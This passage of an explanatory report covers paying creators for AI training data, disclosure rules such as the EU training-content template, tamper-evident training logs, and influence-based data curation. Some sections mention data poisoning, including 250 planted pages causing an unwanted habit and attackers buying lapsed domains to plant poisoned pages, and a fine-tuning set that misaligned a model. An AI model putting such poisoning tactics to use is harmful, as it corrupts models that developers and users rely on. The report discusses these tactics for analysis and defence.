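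Music is a harder case because a song generator may not retrieve anything. In 2025 the Swedish rights society STIM introduced a license that requires AI music companies to use software for tracing generated songs back to licensed works. The company Sureel supplied the first version of the software. Payments based on such software reflect resemblance rather than influence if it only compares recordings. If it estimates influence from the model itself, musicians can't check the scores, because they can't retrain the model.

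### A share of AI revenue

A levy would pay people who will never negotiate a contract. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, called for one in March 2026. Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe* (2026) quotes his proposal that every company selling AI models in Europe, wherever it is based, pay part of its revenue into a central European fund. In return, the law would shield these companies from liability for training on material accessible online. European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its Content* reports that the suggested rate is 1% to 1.5% and that direct licenses would continue alongside the levy.

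Mistral has an obvious interest in this, because it would gain legal protection at a known price and its larger American competitors would have to pay too. The money would go to new content and Europe's cultural sectors, not necessarily to the people whose work has already trained the models.

Open Future published a more detailed version on November 10, 2026, after consulting Mistral and another developer, Black Forest Labs. It works as follows:

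1. A company owes money when it commercially supplies access in the EU to a model trained on publicly available content. The location of the company and of the training doesn't matter.
2. The company pays a percentage of its EU revenue from model access into a single EU fund. Research is exempt, and so is releasing a model under an open-source license, until someone sells access to it.
3. Most of the money goes to creators and rightholders through collective management organizations, which collect and distribute fees on behalf of many rightholders. Creators can't waive the right to payment or collect it individually, and authors and performers have a guaranteed share.
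4. A fixed and significant share goes to institutions that maintain public knowledge, such as libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public service media.

EU law lets companies copy publicly available works for data analysis unless the owner opts out. The proposal would remove this opt-out for training on publicly available text. Owners could still put their text behind a paywall or another access control, which would keep it outside the levy and available for licensing. The levy also wouldn't cover text that a chatbot retrieves to answer a question.

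Losing the reservation hurts authors who object to AI training on principle and want people to read their work for free. Mensch responds that reservations don't work anyway, arguing in a passage reproduced by The Living Library that copyrighted works keep spreading online while the legal tools for protecting them remain patchy and complicated. That weakens the case for relying on reservations, but some authors might prefer an unreliable right of refusal to a small payment.

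Each payment could be very small. Open Future doesn't specify the levy's rate or how the fund would be divided, but if companies earned €10 billion a year from model access in the EU, a 1% levy with 70% of the fund going to rightholders would give them €70 million. Shared equally among 10 million works, that is €7 per work. Sharing by the amount of text would pay more for a long report than a short poem and would reward padding. Techdirt's *Copyright Licensing For AI Training Won't Make Anything "Fair"*, which opposes such payments altogether, argues that nobody can determine which works produced a given output, so payments would have to follow each work's contribution to the training material. Researchers can trace some effects in small models, so the argument overstates the case there, but it fairly describes what a fund for the whole web could manage today.

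Open Future's proposal is a response to a European Commission consultation on copyright and contains no draft law. The Commission wants to improve pay for creators while making it easier for AI companies to use protected works. Open Future argues that individual licensing can't achieve both, because stricter rights reservations restrict access and broader copyright exceptions leave creators unpaid.

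### India's compulsory license

India has considered going further. *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), a working paper from a committee set up by the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), recommends a compulsory license for training on all lawfully accessed copyrighted works, including paywalled works the developer has paid to access. Owners couldn't refuse. Developers would pay a percentage of their revenue from the resulting systems. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and courts could review it. According to AI Spectrum India's *DPIIT publishes first part of working paper on AI-copyright interface*, developers would owe nothing until they commercialized a system.

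The committee first considered voluntary licenses. It rejected them because it concluded that individual owners could hold out for high prices, negotiation would be too expensive for start-ups, and gaps in the available text could make models biased. It also rejected a right to opt out, because small creators may not know about it and can't easily check whether developers respect it. Checking would require detailed disclosure of training data, which the committee thought could hinder innovation. Representatives of the content industry had unanimously asked for voluntary licensing, while most technology companies wanted a general exception with no payment. Nasscom, the technology industry association, formally dissented and proposed an exception with an opt-out.

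A new central body would collect the money, and its member organizations would divide it. Creators could be paid without joining a member organization, but only if they registered their works. Takshashila Institution's *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* (2026) warns that the paperwork might deter many creators and that the money might never reach them, as has happened with Indian welfare funds that collected money but didn't pay it out. It also objects to letting a single official body set both the rate and the shares instead of leaving prices to the market. That objection is less persuasive for millions of small websites, since hardly anyone is offering to buy licenses from them.

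The proposal has stalled. The committee promised a second paper by February but still hadn't prepared one in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). On July 24, 2026, the Delhi High Court refused to order an interim halt to OpenAI's alleged use of articles from the news agency ANI. Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* reports the judge's preliminary view that OpenAI's training was lawful under an existing copyright exception, and that needing licenses from many sources would make language models uneconomic. The ruling doesn't settle whether other developers need licenses, but it gives them less reason to accept a compulsory fee.

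### Compensation for lost profits

The economist Joshua Gans starts from the harm to creators instead of the revenue of AI companies. In an article for the Rotman School of Management, Gans proposes that AI companies should be free to train on any content. A creator whose business suffers could then force the provider to pay

$$\text{compensation} = \text{profits if the AI did not exist} - \text{current profits}.$$

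If a recipe site would have earned \$100,000 this year but earns \$70,000 because people ask a chatbot instead, the chatbot's provider would owe the site \$30,000. The creator couldn't block training or collect punitive damages. A site with no losses would get nothing, however much the model learned from it, because its owner has as much reason to keep writing as before.

Gans (2026), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, argues that training sets contain too much content for developers and copyright holders to negotiate over all of it. Full copyright protection works better when AI would do creators a lot of harm, and no protection works better when their content matters a lot for the quality of the model. A lawmaker has to choose between them before knowing how much harm each creator will suffer. Gans shows that settling claims afterward, which avoids this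 guesswork, can produce higher expected social welfare than either rule. Gans's 2024 slides, *Copyright Policy Options for Generative AI*, describe an earlier version in which compensation was due only if the harm exceeded a threshold. This would spare courts minor disputes but leave small losses uncompensated.

Gans's formula doesn't require an influence score, but it still relies on a counterfactual. It compares today's market with one in which the AI doesn't exist, whereas influence compares the model with one trained on different data. An encyclopedia publisher could lose most of its readers to chatbots even if deleting its copy of every article from the training data would leave the models unchanged, because many other sites carry the same text. Gans's formula would compensate the publisher for the whole loss, while leave-one-out payments would give it almost nothing.

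The main weakness is that proving a loss is expensive. Nobody can observe what profit the recipe site would have made without the AI. Its readers may have left because of a new competitor, a change in search rankings or a fall in advertising rates, and the provider's lawyers would raise each of these. If an economist's report and a lawyer cost \$50,000, the owner would spend more than the \$30,000 at stake. A large publisher with a loss of \$30 million could afford the same work, so this scheme could favor big rightholders, as licensing does.

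According to Mondaq's *Copyright and generative AI*, the lack of measurable harm to book sales or licensing decided a US copyright case against Meta. The Barrister Group's *Applying the user principle to large scale AI text ingestion* notes that authors struggle to prove lost sales, and discusses an alternative from English law. Under the user principle, a court awards what a reasonable buyer would have paid a reasonable seller for permission just before the infringement. Authors then don't have to prove a loss, but someone still has to estimate the price of a license that was never negotiated.

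A legislature could make the AI company prove that it didn't cause the loss, or let creators in the same trade share the cost of one study. It could also set standard payments for typical losses, which would help small creators most but would replace Gans's individual compensation with something close to a levy.

### One engineer and three web pages

Suppose an independent engineer has published three free web pages that explain how to repair a discontinued pump. No other text explains this, so a chatbot can answer questions about the repair only if it was trained on those pages. The engineer used to earn \$20,000 a year advising the pump's owners and now earns \$12,000 because many of them ask a chatbot instead. Replacing the pages would cost a developer \$10,000.

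| Scheme | Payment to the engineer |
|---|---|
| Settlement like the authors' | Nothing for web pages; about \$3,127 for an eligible book, before any publisher's share |
| Negotiated license | At most \$10,000, and probably nothing once the pages are free online |
| Levy with equal shares | €21 a year at €7 per page |
| Lost profits | \$8,000 a year, minus the cost of proof |

None of these amounts depends directly on how much the pages changed the model. The license fee comes closest, because the developer's best alternative to paying it is to replace the pages, but the engineer gave up most of that bargaining power by publishing them for free. Lost profits look generous only because the engineer had a business to lose, and a retired engineer who wrote the same pages as a hobby would get nothing under that measure.

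The levy seems the least fair, since three pages that taught the model nothing would earn the same €21. But the pages that did help were useful only because the model could already interpret a vague complaint about a noisy pump and write clear instructions, and those skills seem to come from a great many other documents. Since so many people helped create the value, it may make sense to share the money widely. Keller's *Beyond AI and copyright*, the forerunner of Open Future's proposal, defends a levy on these grounds, as a way to support everyone who sustains the shared stock of information and not just copyright owners.

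Whether broad sharing costs the engineer money also depends on how much revenue questions about the pump bring in. Suppose they are one in ten million of all questions, and every question brings in equal revenue. If total revenue is €10 billion a year, pump questions bring in €1,000, and a 1% levy on that is €10. Even if the engineer received all of it, that would be less than the €21 from equal shares. If one question in ten thousand depended on the engineer's pages, pump questions would bring in €1 million and the levy on them would be €10,000, so broad sharing could cost the engineer thousands of euros. But a subject that popular would normally attract many other writers, and the engineer's pages would no longer be decisive.

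A levy can also reach contributors whom no influence score would identify. For example, a library may host the only surviving scan of a pump manual. The library didn't write the manual, but the model couldn't have learned from it without the library. Open Future's fund would reserve money for such institutions. India's would pay only registered rightholders, as Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* points out.

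But broad sharing gives the engineer little reason to write a fourth page. Under Open Future's proposal, the engineer could put new instructions behind a login and offer them to developers at a price close to the cost of replacing the instructions. That could restore the incentive for specialists with rare knowledge, but pump owners could no longer read the instructions for free.

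## Do disclosure rules reveal the documents that matter?

The engineer who wrote three web pages about a discontinued pump can't expect payment from a developer without some evidence that the developer used them. A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, has run into this problem in its suit against Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its news articles. The Hungarian court referred four questions, two of them about training, to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the Court of Justice on November 3 to treat those two as hypothetical, because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained its models on the company's articles. Szpunar considered the other two, about articles the chatbot retrieves to answer users, admissible because Google has presumably used the company's articles that way. An advocate general's opinion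 doesn't bind the court.

Disclosure rules could supply this kind of evidence and help researchers find the documents behind a model's behavior. Both depend largely on whether developers have to name individual documents, websites, datasets or only types of data.

### What the EU template requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the required form. The summary covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning, but the detail required depends on where the text came from.

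| Source of the text | What the provider has to disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type (such as text or images), and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightholders | Whether there is any, and of what type |
| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
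| Websites the provider scraped | The crawlers, the collection period, a description of the content and the top 10% of domain names by size of content |
| Users | The products that collected the data |
| Synthetic text | The models that generated it |
| Anything else, such as examples written by contractors | A description in words |

Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. Providers report the total amount of text only as one of three ranges, and the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They don't have to reveal how much of each source they used.

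The Commission considers that naming individual works would go beyond a summary. For websites that aren't on the list, it recommends but does not require that providers tell rightholders on request whether they scraped a given domain and trained on its content.

According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, the template accepts broad ranges and greatly dilutes the transparency needed to hold providers accountable. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, argues by contrast that nobody should misuse the template to demand overly detailed information when trade secrets are at stake. Preparing a summary also takes staff and money.

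### What developers have published

The duty took effect in August 2025 for new models. Five months later, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, reported finding no summary from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, and a similar document for Phi-4 that Microsoft had not labeled as the required summary.

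They scored all five documents on up to 242 points, giving more weight to important questions. The transparency score covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness score covers whether readers can easily obtain and understand it.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | 87.0% | 94.7% |
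| SmolLM3 | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | 33.3% | 24.5% |

The Phi-4 document was missing whole sections. Microsoft answered the form's question about the use of public data by saying that it follows the laws on personal information.

These scores mainly show how well a developer filled in the form, and even a well-completed form may contain little about individual documents. Bria's summary describes training only on licensed data, for which the template requires hardly any detail. The summary earned an A for usefulness, although Bria didn't have to name any licensed works.

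The large developers have since published summaries. In early December 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website by the same researchers, listed 80 summaries, of which the researchers had graded 64. The best grades went mostly to small developers and public projects. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Google's Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+. The researchers found no summary for another 46 models that seemed to require one, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

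A published description of training data can be so vague that it is nearly useless for finding a source. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, as quoted by Open Future, includes "other datasets that Google acquires or generates in the course of its business operations", a category that could include almost any text.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. Its AI Office, which is responsible for them, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published a summary or had not answered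 informal questions. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine it for not replying. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for failing to publish a proper summary.

The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These could be important because an employee may know that a summary omits a source when outsiders can't tell. But according to the Commission's notice, the office will not check whether a provider used a particular work. Strict enforcement would therefore produce more complete lists of domains and datasets, but not lists of documents. Many older models have no summary yet, since providers have until August 2027 for models released before the duty began.

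### Rules in the United States and Britain

California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind any generative AI system released since January 2022 (Goodwin, *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*, 2026). The summary must cover twelve categories of information, such as the sources or owners of the datasets and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. The law has no equivalent of the EU's domain list.

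Developers have interpreted "high-level" to allow general descriptions. OpenAI's statement lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labelers (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*). An author can't tell from this list whether OpenAI used a particular book. PYMNTS found that Anthropic's first filing was similarly general.

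The law also gives developers no strong reason to write more. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law assigns enforcement to no particular agency and sets no standard format. California's attorney general could probably sue under the state's unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to \$2,500 per violation. That is less than the roughly \$3,100 per listed book in Anthropic's settlement with authors. A frank disclosure could give copyright owners the evidence for a much larger lawsuit, so a developer may decide that a vague disclosure is cheaper, even if it breaks the law.

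Shen and colleagues compare training data disclosure with food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI transparency. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and it later stopped random checks. Food inspectors can at least test a product in a laboratory. No comparable test can establish a model's full list of training data from its answers, because a model can learn from a text without ever reproducing it.

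xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued on December 29, 2025 to have the law struck down, as Goodwin (2026) reports. It argues that the law forces it to give up trade secrets and compels speech, in violation of the Fifth and First Amendments. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law modest on its face but considers the suit worth following as a preview of constitutional arguments. In March a federal judge refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continues. California defended that ruling on appeal by arguing that the law serves an important public interest in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had published no decision ten days later, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Can California force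 AI companies to reveal their training data?*

The TRAIN Act, a federal bill that Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in July 2025, would let copyright owners seek disclosure about individual works. An owner who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on their work could get a subpoena from a court clerk for records that identify the work. If the developer didn't comply, courts would presume that it had copied the work unless it could show otherwise. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

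Britain has no such duty, and the government hasn't decided whether to create one. A petition by Phelan, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for a law requiring developers to disclose copyrighted works in enough detail for creators to identify their own. It passed 10,000 signatures, which obliges the government to respond. The government's reply of August 27, 2026 says that a review of creators' control over their works, announced in March, will look at best practice on "input transparency" (disclosure of what goes into training). The review will consider what information creators would find useful and what developers could reasonably provide.

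### 250 pages on small websites

Suppose a developer's crawler collects text from 10 million domains, and 250 pages, each on a different small website, cause an unwanted behavior in the model. Under the EU template, the developer lists the largest million domains. If each of the 250 sites has only a few pages, the list would probably omit all of them. A small firm would list only 1,000 domains, or one in 10,000.

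Ranking by size fails here because influential documents can make up a tiny share of the training text, as they did in the poisoning experiments. Even if the list included the 250 sites, a researcher would have a million names and no indication of which pages to read.

If the pages are posts on a large blogging platform, the platform will be on the list. But the template requires only the main domain name, in the form "example.com", so a single entry covers the 250 posts and millions of others without distinguishing them.

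The developer may also have taken the pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, instead of collecting them itself. The template treats such an archive as a public dataset, so the developer has to name it but doesn't have to list its domains. This can be more helpful than a domain list because anyone can download and search the archive. But developers usually train on only part of it and have to describe only in general terms how they chose that part, so a page's presence in the archive doesn't show that the model was trained on that page.

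Disclosure rules require even less detail about fine-tuning sets. If a developer used 10 trillion tokens of public text, a public dataset would need more than 300 billion tokens to cross the 3% threshold. A public set of 6,000 bad examples, like the career advice that misaligned a model, would fall far below it. If contractors wrote the examples, the developer would only have to describe them in general terms. Yet a few hundred documents affect a model's behavior most clearly in these small sets.

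A defender of the rules could reply that legislators wrote them for copyright and privacy claims, not to explain a model's behavior. This is a good argument. The AI Act's explanation of the summary mentions helping copyright holders and others exercise their rights. Size is a sensible criterion for that purpose, because a publisher with a million scraped articles usually has more at stake than someone with three pages.

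The reply doesn't cover all of the EU's aims for the summary, which, according to the Commission's notice, also include letting researchers evaluate a model's limitations and the potential risks and harms associated with its data. A list sorted by size may help someone study the balance of languages in the data, but it is poorly suited to tracing a harmful behavior to its source in the data.

The rules also serve small rightholders badly, even when judged by the rules' own goals. Shen and colleagues worked out the minimum disclosure that each goal of data transparency would require. An author checking whether a developer used a certain book, or a person checking whether the data included their personal information, would need at least a yes-or-no lookup. The study found that no current policy requires one.

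Another objection, from Orr, is that knowing what is in a dataset doesn't explain why a developer put it there, and that developers reveal little about how their crawlers choose pages. Earlier research found that crawlers can favor older, well-linked English-language sites run by institutions. The EU template requires providers to describe how they remove illegal content, but not the choices they make to improve a model's abilities. Those choices may determine whether any of the 250 pages reach the model.

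### What a provenance record could contain

A provenance record would change the unit of disclosure from the website or dataset to the document. For the pump manual, it might include:

- Fingerprints: short codes computed from the scanned file and from the cleaned text that the model trained on.
- Source and license: the web address, the date of collection, and the terms at that time, including any objection to AI training.
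- Processing: how the developer converted, filtered and divided the text, and which duplicates it removed.
- Training: every run that used the manual, at what stage, and how many times.
- Synthetic text: links to any training text that a model generated from the manual.

A fingerprint is normally a hash, a fixed-length number that a standard formula produces from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a comma gives a completely different one, so another library's scan of the manual won't match if it has one misread letter. A useful system would also need approximate matching, such as comparing many short overlapping strings of words. Shen and colleagues note that lookups depend on a text's length and uniqueness. For example, a short safety warning that appears in hundreds of manuals can't be traced to one of them.

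Disclosure records can also mislead when a developer removes duplicates. Suppose a developer finds the encyclopedia article about the moon on a thousand websites and keeps one copy. If the record lists only the address of that copy, the other 999 site owners will learn that their pages were not used. That is true, but an author who asks about one of those pages could wrongly conclude that the developer did not use the article.

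Repeating a text in training can change its effect, as it did with the smallest sets of bad advice. A record that shows only whether a text was used would leave out how many times it was used.

Linking synthetic text to its source documents would close a large gap in disclosure. Suppose a developer has a model turn the manual into 40 questions and answers, then trains the next model on those alone. A search of the training data would not find the manual, although everything the new model knows about the pump may come from it. The EU template requires the developer to name the model that generated the questions, but not the manual. The developer can easily record the link when it gives the manual to the model as a source. When a model writes about pumps from memory, there is no single source to record, and finding the documents behind its answers again requires attribution.

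Storing the records is unlikely to be difficult. At one kilobyte each, records for a billion documents would need one terabyte, a tiny fraction of the space for compressed gradients of a large model's training data. Developers would find it much harder to trace the origins of text they collected years ago from datasets others had already processed. The Commission allows for this by letting providers of older models leave gaps if they explain why the information is unavailable or disproportionately hard to retrieve.

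### A log that exposes tampering

A developer facing a lawsuit has a reason to alter its records. Xu and colleagues designed a training log that would make later changes detectable. Below, $H$ is a hash function, and $\Vert$ means that one piece of data follows another.

1. Before training, the developer combines the list of documents into a single hash, $C_D$. It also hashes the starting parameters together with a random number, which gives $C_0$. The random number stops outsiders from confirming a guess about the parameters.
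2. After each training step, or at regular checkpoints, the developer adds an entry to the log. The entry contains the step number, the IDs of the documents in the batch, the model's test scores and a hash of its new parameters.
3. Each entry is chained to the previous ones, starting from $h_0 = C_0$:

$$h_t = H\left(h_{t-1} \,\Vert\, \text{entry}_t\right).$$

Changing one entry changes its hash and every later hash in the chain. An auditor can recompute the chain, compare the last hash with the one the developer gave at the end of training, and check that the final parameters belong to the model in question.

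The single hash for the documents comes from a Merkle tree. With four documents, the developer hashes each one, hashes the results in pairs, and then hashes the two pair results together. To show that the third document is in the tree, the developer supplies the hash of the fourth and the combined hash of the first two. Anyone who has the third document can use these to recompute the final hash. Even for a billion documents, the developer needs to supply only about 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

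This proves that a document is in the list, but proving that one is absent requires an extra step, such as sorting the list by hash and showing the two neighboring entries that the missing document would fall between.

Xu and colleagues build the log's tree from document IDs so that an auditor doesn't need the text. If the IDs are only serial numbers, a developer could replace a document's text without changing the final hash. Using each document's hash as its ID would solve this.

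Someone other than the developer must also hold the chain's last hash. Otherwise, the developer can change an entry, recompute all the later hashes and present the result as the original. Xu and colleagues suggest recording the hash on a blockchain as a possible extension. Depositing it with a regulator would presumably also work.

More seriously, the log doesn't prove that the developer trained on exactly the listed documents. A company could train on pirated books and leave them out of the log. Xu and colleagues don't include the cryptographic methods that could prove each training step correct, because these are much more complex. An auditor could instead rerun a few randomly chosen steps from saved parameters, since an unlisted document in the batch would change the result. But hashes match only if the parameters are identical. The prototype rounds them to eight decimal places, which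 is feasible for its small classifier. Training a language model on thousands of processors may not be repeatable to that precision, so the auditor would have to compare the parameters themselves and allow for small differences.

### Who should be able to search the records?

Developers could make provenance records public, answer individual requests from rightholders, or open them only to auditors bound by confidentiality.

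| | Public list of documents | Lookup for rightholders | Confidential audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low once the records exist | Moderate, for a search service and identity checks | High, for expert staff and secure access |
| Trade secrets | Competitors see the whole selection | Each answer reveals little, but many together reveal a lot | Only auditors see them |
| Privacy | Anyone can see whose pages the developer used | Safe only if people can search just for their own material | Only auditors see personal data |
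| Help to poisoners | Shows which small sites pass the filters | Confirms that a planted page got through | Little |
| Can it turn up a document nobody suspected? | Yes, if the text is still available | No | Yes |

A public list would be the most useful for independent researchers, who could collect the same text and run their own experiments. But an attacker who wants to plant 250 documents could also use it to find small sites that several developers have used, buy the domains that have lapsed, and put the poisoned pages there. The EU's ranking by size happens to reduce this risk, because it keeps most small sites off the list.

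Publishing hashes instead of addresses wouldn't fully protect privacy. If a document is a form letter in which only the patient's name and diagnosis vary, someone could hash the letter with every plausible combination and check which hash is on the list. The developer could prevent this by adding a secret random number to each document before hashing it, but then authors couldn't search for their own work without the developer's help.

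A lookup helps an author who wants to ask about a specific work. The publisher Like Company could have used one to find out whether Google trained on its articles. A lookup is of little use to a researcher who notices a strange habit in a model, because the researcher doesn't know which document to ask about. To keep competitors from reconstructing the corpus through millions of requests, a developer could limit each person to works or websites they can show they own. An attacker could still check whether the developer had used poisoned pages from the attacker's own site. Delaying answers until training is over would prevent the attacker from adjusting the pages for that model, but not for the next one.

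Someone also has to check that the developer's answers are true. Shen and colleagues point out that this requires access to the training data, and that it's very hard to confirm that a developer has reported everything. Lookups would therefore need at least occasional audits to be reliable.

Besides checking the records, auditors with access to the training documents and the model's parameters could estimate how much each document contributed to a behavior that worries them. They wouldn't have to guess which web pages the model was trained on, as Choe and colleagues did for Llama 3. But processing a corpus the size of Llama 3's would cost millions of dollars, so a regulator could do it for only a few models. The public would also have to trust the auditors' conclusions without seeing the evidence. Auditors could help by publishing their methods and overall findings, as long as these didn't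 identify the vulnerable sources.

A reasonable arrangement would use all three at different levels of detail. The public would get a summary of the main sources and of how the developer selects text, rightholders could look up their own works, and auditors could see everything. This would add costs for developers that don't yet keep such records, and the rules would probably have to ask less of small firms, as the EU's already do. The lookup seems easiest to add to existing rules because the Commission already recommends a limited version of it.

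### What a record can't prove

A complete record would show which batch and training step included the pump manual, but not how the model would have differed without it. Each copy of the moon article could also have a record, however little that copy matters on its own.

In one of the checks in Xu and colleagues' log, an auditor tests a seller's claim that some data improved the model by checking that the recorded test scores are consistent with it. This doesn't show that the data caused the improvement. Suppose accuracy rises from 80.0% to 80.2% after a step whose batch contained the seller's document and 999 others. The scores are consistent with the claim, but the other documents or noise could have caused the rise, so a worthless document in a good batch would pass the check.

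Naggita and LaChance proposed documentation cards for data values. The cards describe how someone measured a document's value, so they would complement a provenance record, but neither the cards nor the record can replace the measurement.

A document's absence from the records is more informative than its presence. If the records are complete and contain neither the document nor any copy or synthetic text made from it, the model can't have learned from it directly. A developer could use this to reject a mistaken claim for payment without estimating any influence scores.

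Some claims require showing only that a document was in a dataset. Anthropic's settlement, for example, didn't require anyone to show that a book had changed a model, and a license that charges for access could work the same way. A royalty based on influence or an explanation of a model's behavior would also need evidence of how the document affected the model.

In the case of the 250 pages, an auditor with full records could search for pages that contain an unusual phrase, notice that they all entered the corpus in the same month, and treat them as a group. That would be a strong lead, but the auditor would still have to train a comparison model without the pages to find out whether they caused the habit.

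## Can developers curate by influence?

A developer who suspects that 250 pages gave its model a strange habit can do what an outside auditor usually can't, which is to take the pages out and train again. This is one form of curation, which covers selecting, removing, reweighting and rewriting training documents. Developers already do a lot of it with cheap filters, such as classifiers that reject badly written pages. Curating by influence starts from a behavior instead and works back to the documents behind it:

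1. Choose a target behavior and a way to measure it, such as the share of prompts that get an insulting reply.
2. Score the training documents by their estimated influence on that behavior.
3. Change the data, for example by deleting the documents with the highest scores.
4. Retrain the model. Train another model after making the same change to an equal number of random documents.
5. Compare the two on prompts that played no part in the scoring, and check for side effects such as weaker language ability.

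The random comparison is essential because deleting almost any large part of a dataset changes a model somewhat.

### Toxic words in ordinary documents

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) used this procedure to make language models less toxic. They trained Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, on a billion tokens of web text. Then they estimated each document's influence on a large set of toxic sentences, deleted the documents with the highest scores, and retrained the model from scratch.

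Deleting the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting the top half reduced it by 33%, but also raised perplexity by 21% and lowered accuracy on a word-prediction test by 13%. Some of that damage may have come from training on half as much text.

One problem is that a document's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. Suppose a 2,000-token forum thread contains 20 abusive tokens that score 1 each, and the rest score 0. A harmless article of the same length whose tokens each score 0.02 would total 40, twice the thread's score. Coalson and colleagues found that high-scoring documents often contained many common words and punctuation marks unrelated to toxicity. Deleting the thread would also remove its 1,980 harmless tokens.

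Their method, IF-Guide, therefore works on tokens:

1. Score each token by its influence on toxic sentences minus its influence on harmless ones. The subtraction largely cancels the effect of common words.
2. Flag the top 1% of tokens, and rank documents by how many flagged tokens they contain and how high those tokens score.
3. Go down the ranking and select each flagged token and its immediate neighbors, until the selection makes up 2% of all tokens.
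4. Train on the full text, but penalize the model for predicting the selected tokens.

If $T$ is the set of selected tokens and $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j \notin T} \log p_j + \lambda \sum_{j \in T} \log p_j.$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the model still reads the selected tokens as context but doesn't learn to predict them. With $\lambda = 1$, the setting Coalson and colleagues chose, it learns to avoid them. Larger values made training unstable, and the models repeated tokens endlessly.

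The table shows results for a model with 410 million parameters. For each prompt, the researchers generated 25 completions and checked whether any was toxic.

| Change to training | Prompts with a toxic completion | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 20.8 |
| Replace documents that contain listed words | 42.4% | 20.6 |
| Replace documents that a toxicity classifier flags | 33.4% | 20.6 |
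| Ignore the selected tokens | 26% | 20.8 |
| Penalize the selected tokens | 8.5% | 21.9 |

Across four models with up to about a billion parameters, penalizing the selected tokens reduced toxicity 4- to 10-fold, depending on the model and the measure. Subtler toxicity, such as stereotyping, fell only 2- to 3-fold. The side effects were larger for the two biggest models, whose perplexity rose by 19% and 29%. Coalson and colleagues suspect that these models had too little training data. When they applied the method while fine-tuning already trained models, perplexity rose by at most 0.5%.

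Not all of the improvement can be credited to the switch from documents to tokens, because IF-Guide also changed the scoring and replaced deletion with a penalty. Ignoring the selected tokens, which is closer to deletion, cut the share of prompts with a toxic completion by a little more than half. That is still a larger reduction than the classifier achieved by replacing whole documents, so selecting tokens instead of documents probably helps.

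But the classifier was far better than influence scores at choosing whole documents. On the 160-million-parameter model, replacing the documents it flagged cut the share of prompts with a toxic completion by 46%. The classifier had an advantage because it also graded the results, but the gap is large, so much of the failure of document deletion seems to come from poor document scores. Documents are a coarse unit for this purpose, though removing them can still work if a developer picks the right ones.

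### Deleting an example or rewriting it

Deletion is also less effective when many examples teach the same thing, because the model can still learn it from the examples that remain, as Paulo and colleagues found with harmful career advice. Rewriting an example replaces the unwanted lesson with a different one.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared reweighting training examples with rewriting them on four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The target behavior was declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They ranked the fine-tuning examples by estimated influence on this behavior, then selected the 2.5% estimated to help it most and the 2.5% estimated to harm it most. They deleted each group, doubled its weight, or kept its questions and replaced each answer with an admission that the model couldn't answer reliably.

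Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weights didn't help. Rewriting the examples worked much better. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined to answer.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
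| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

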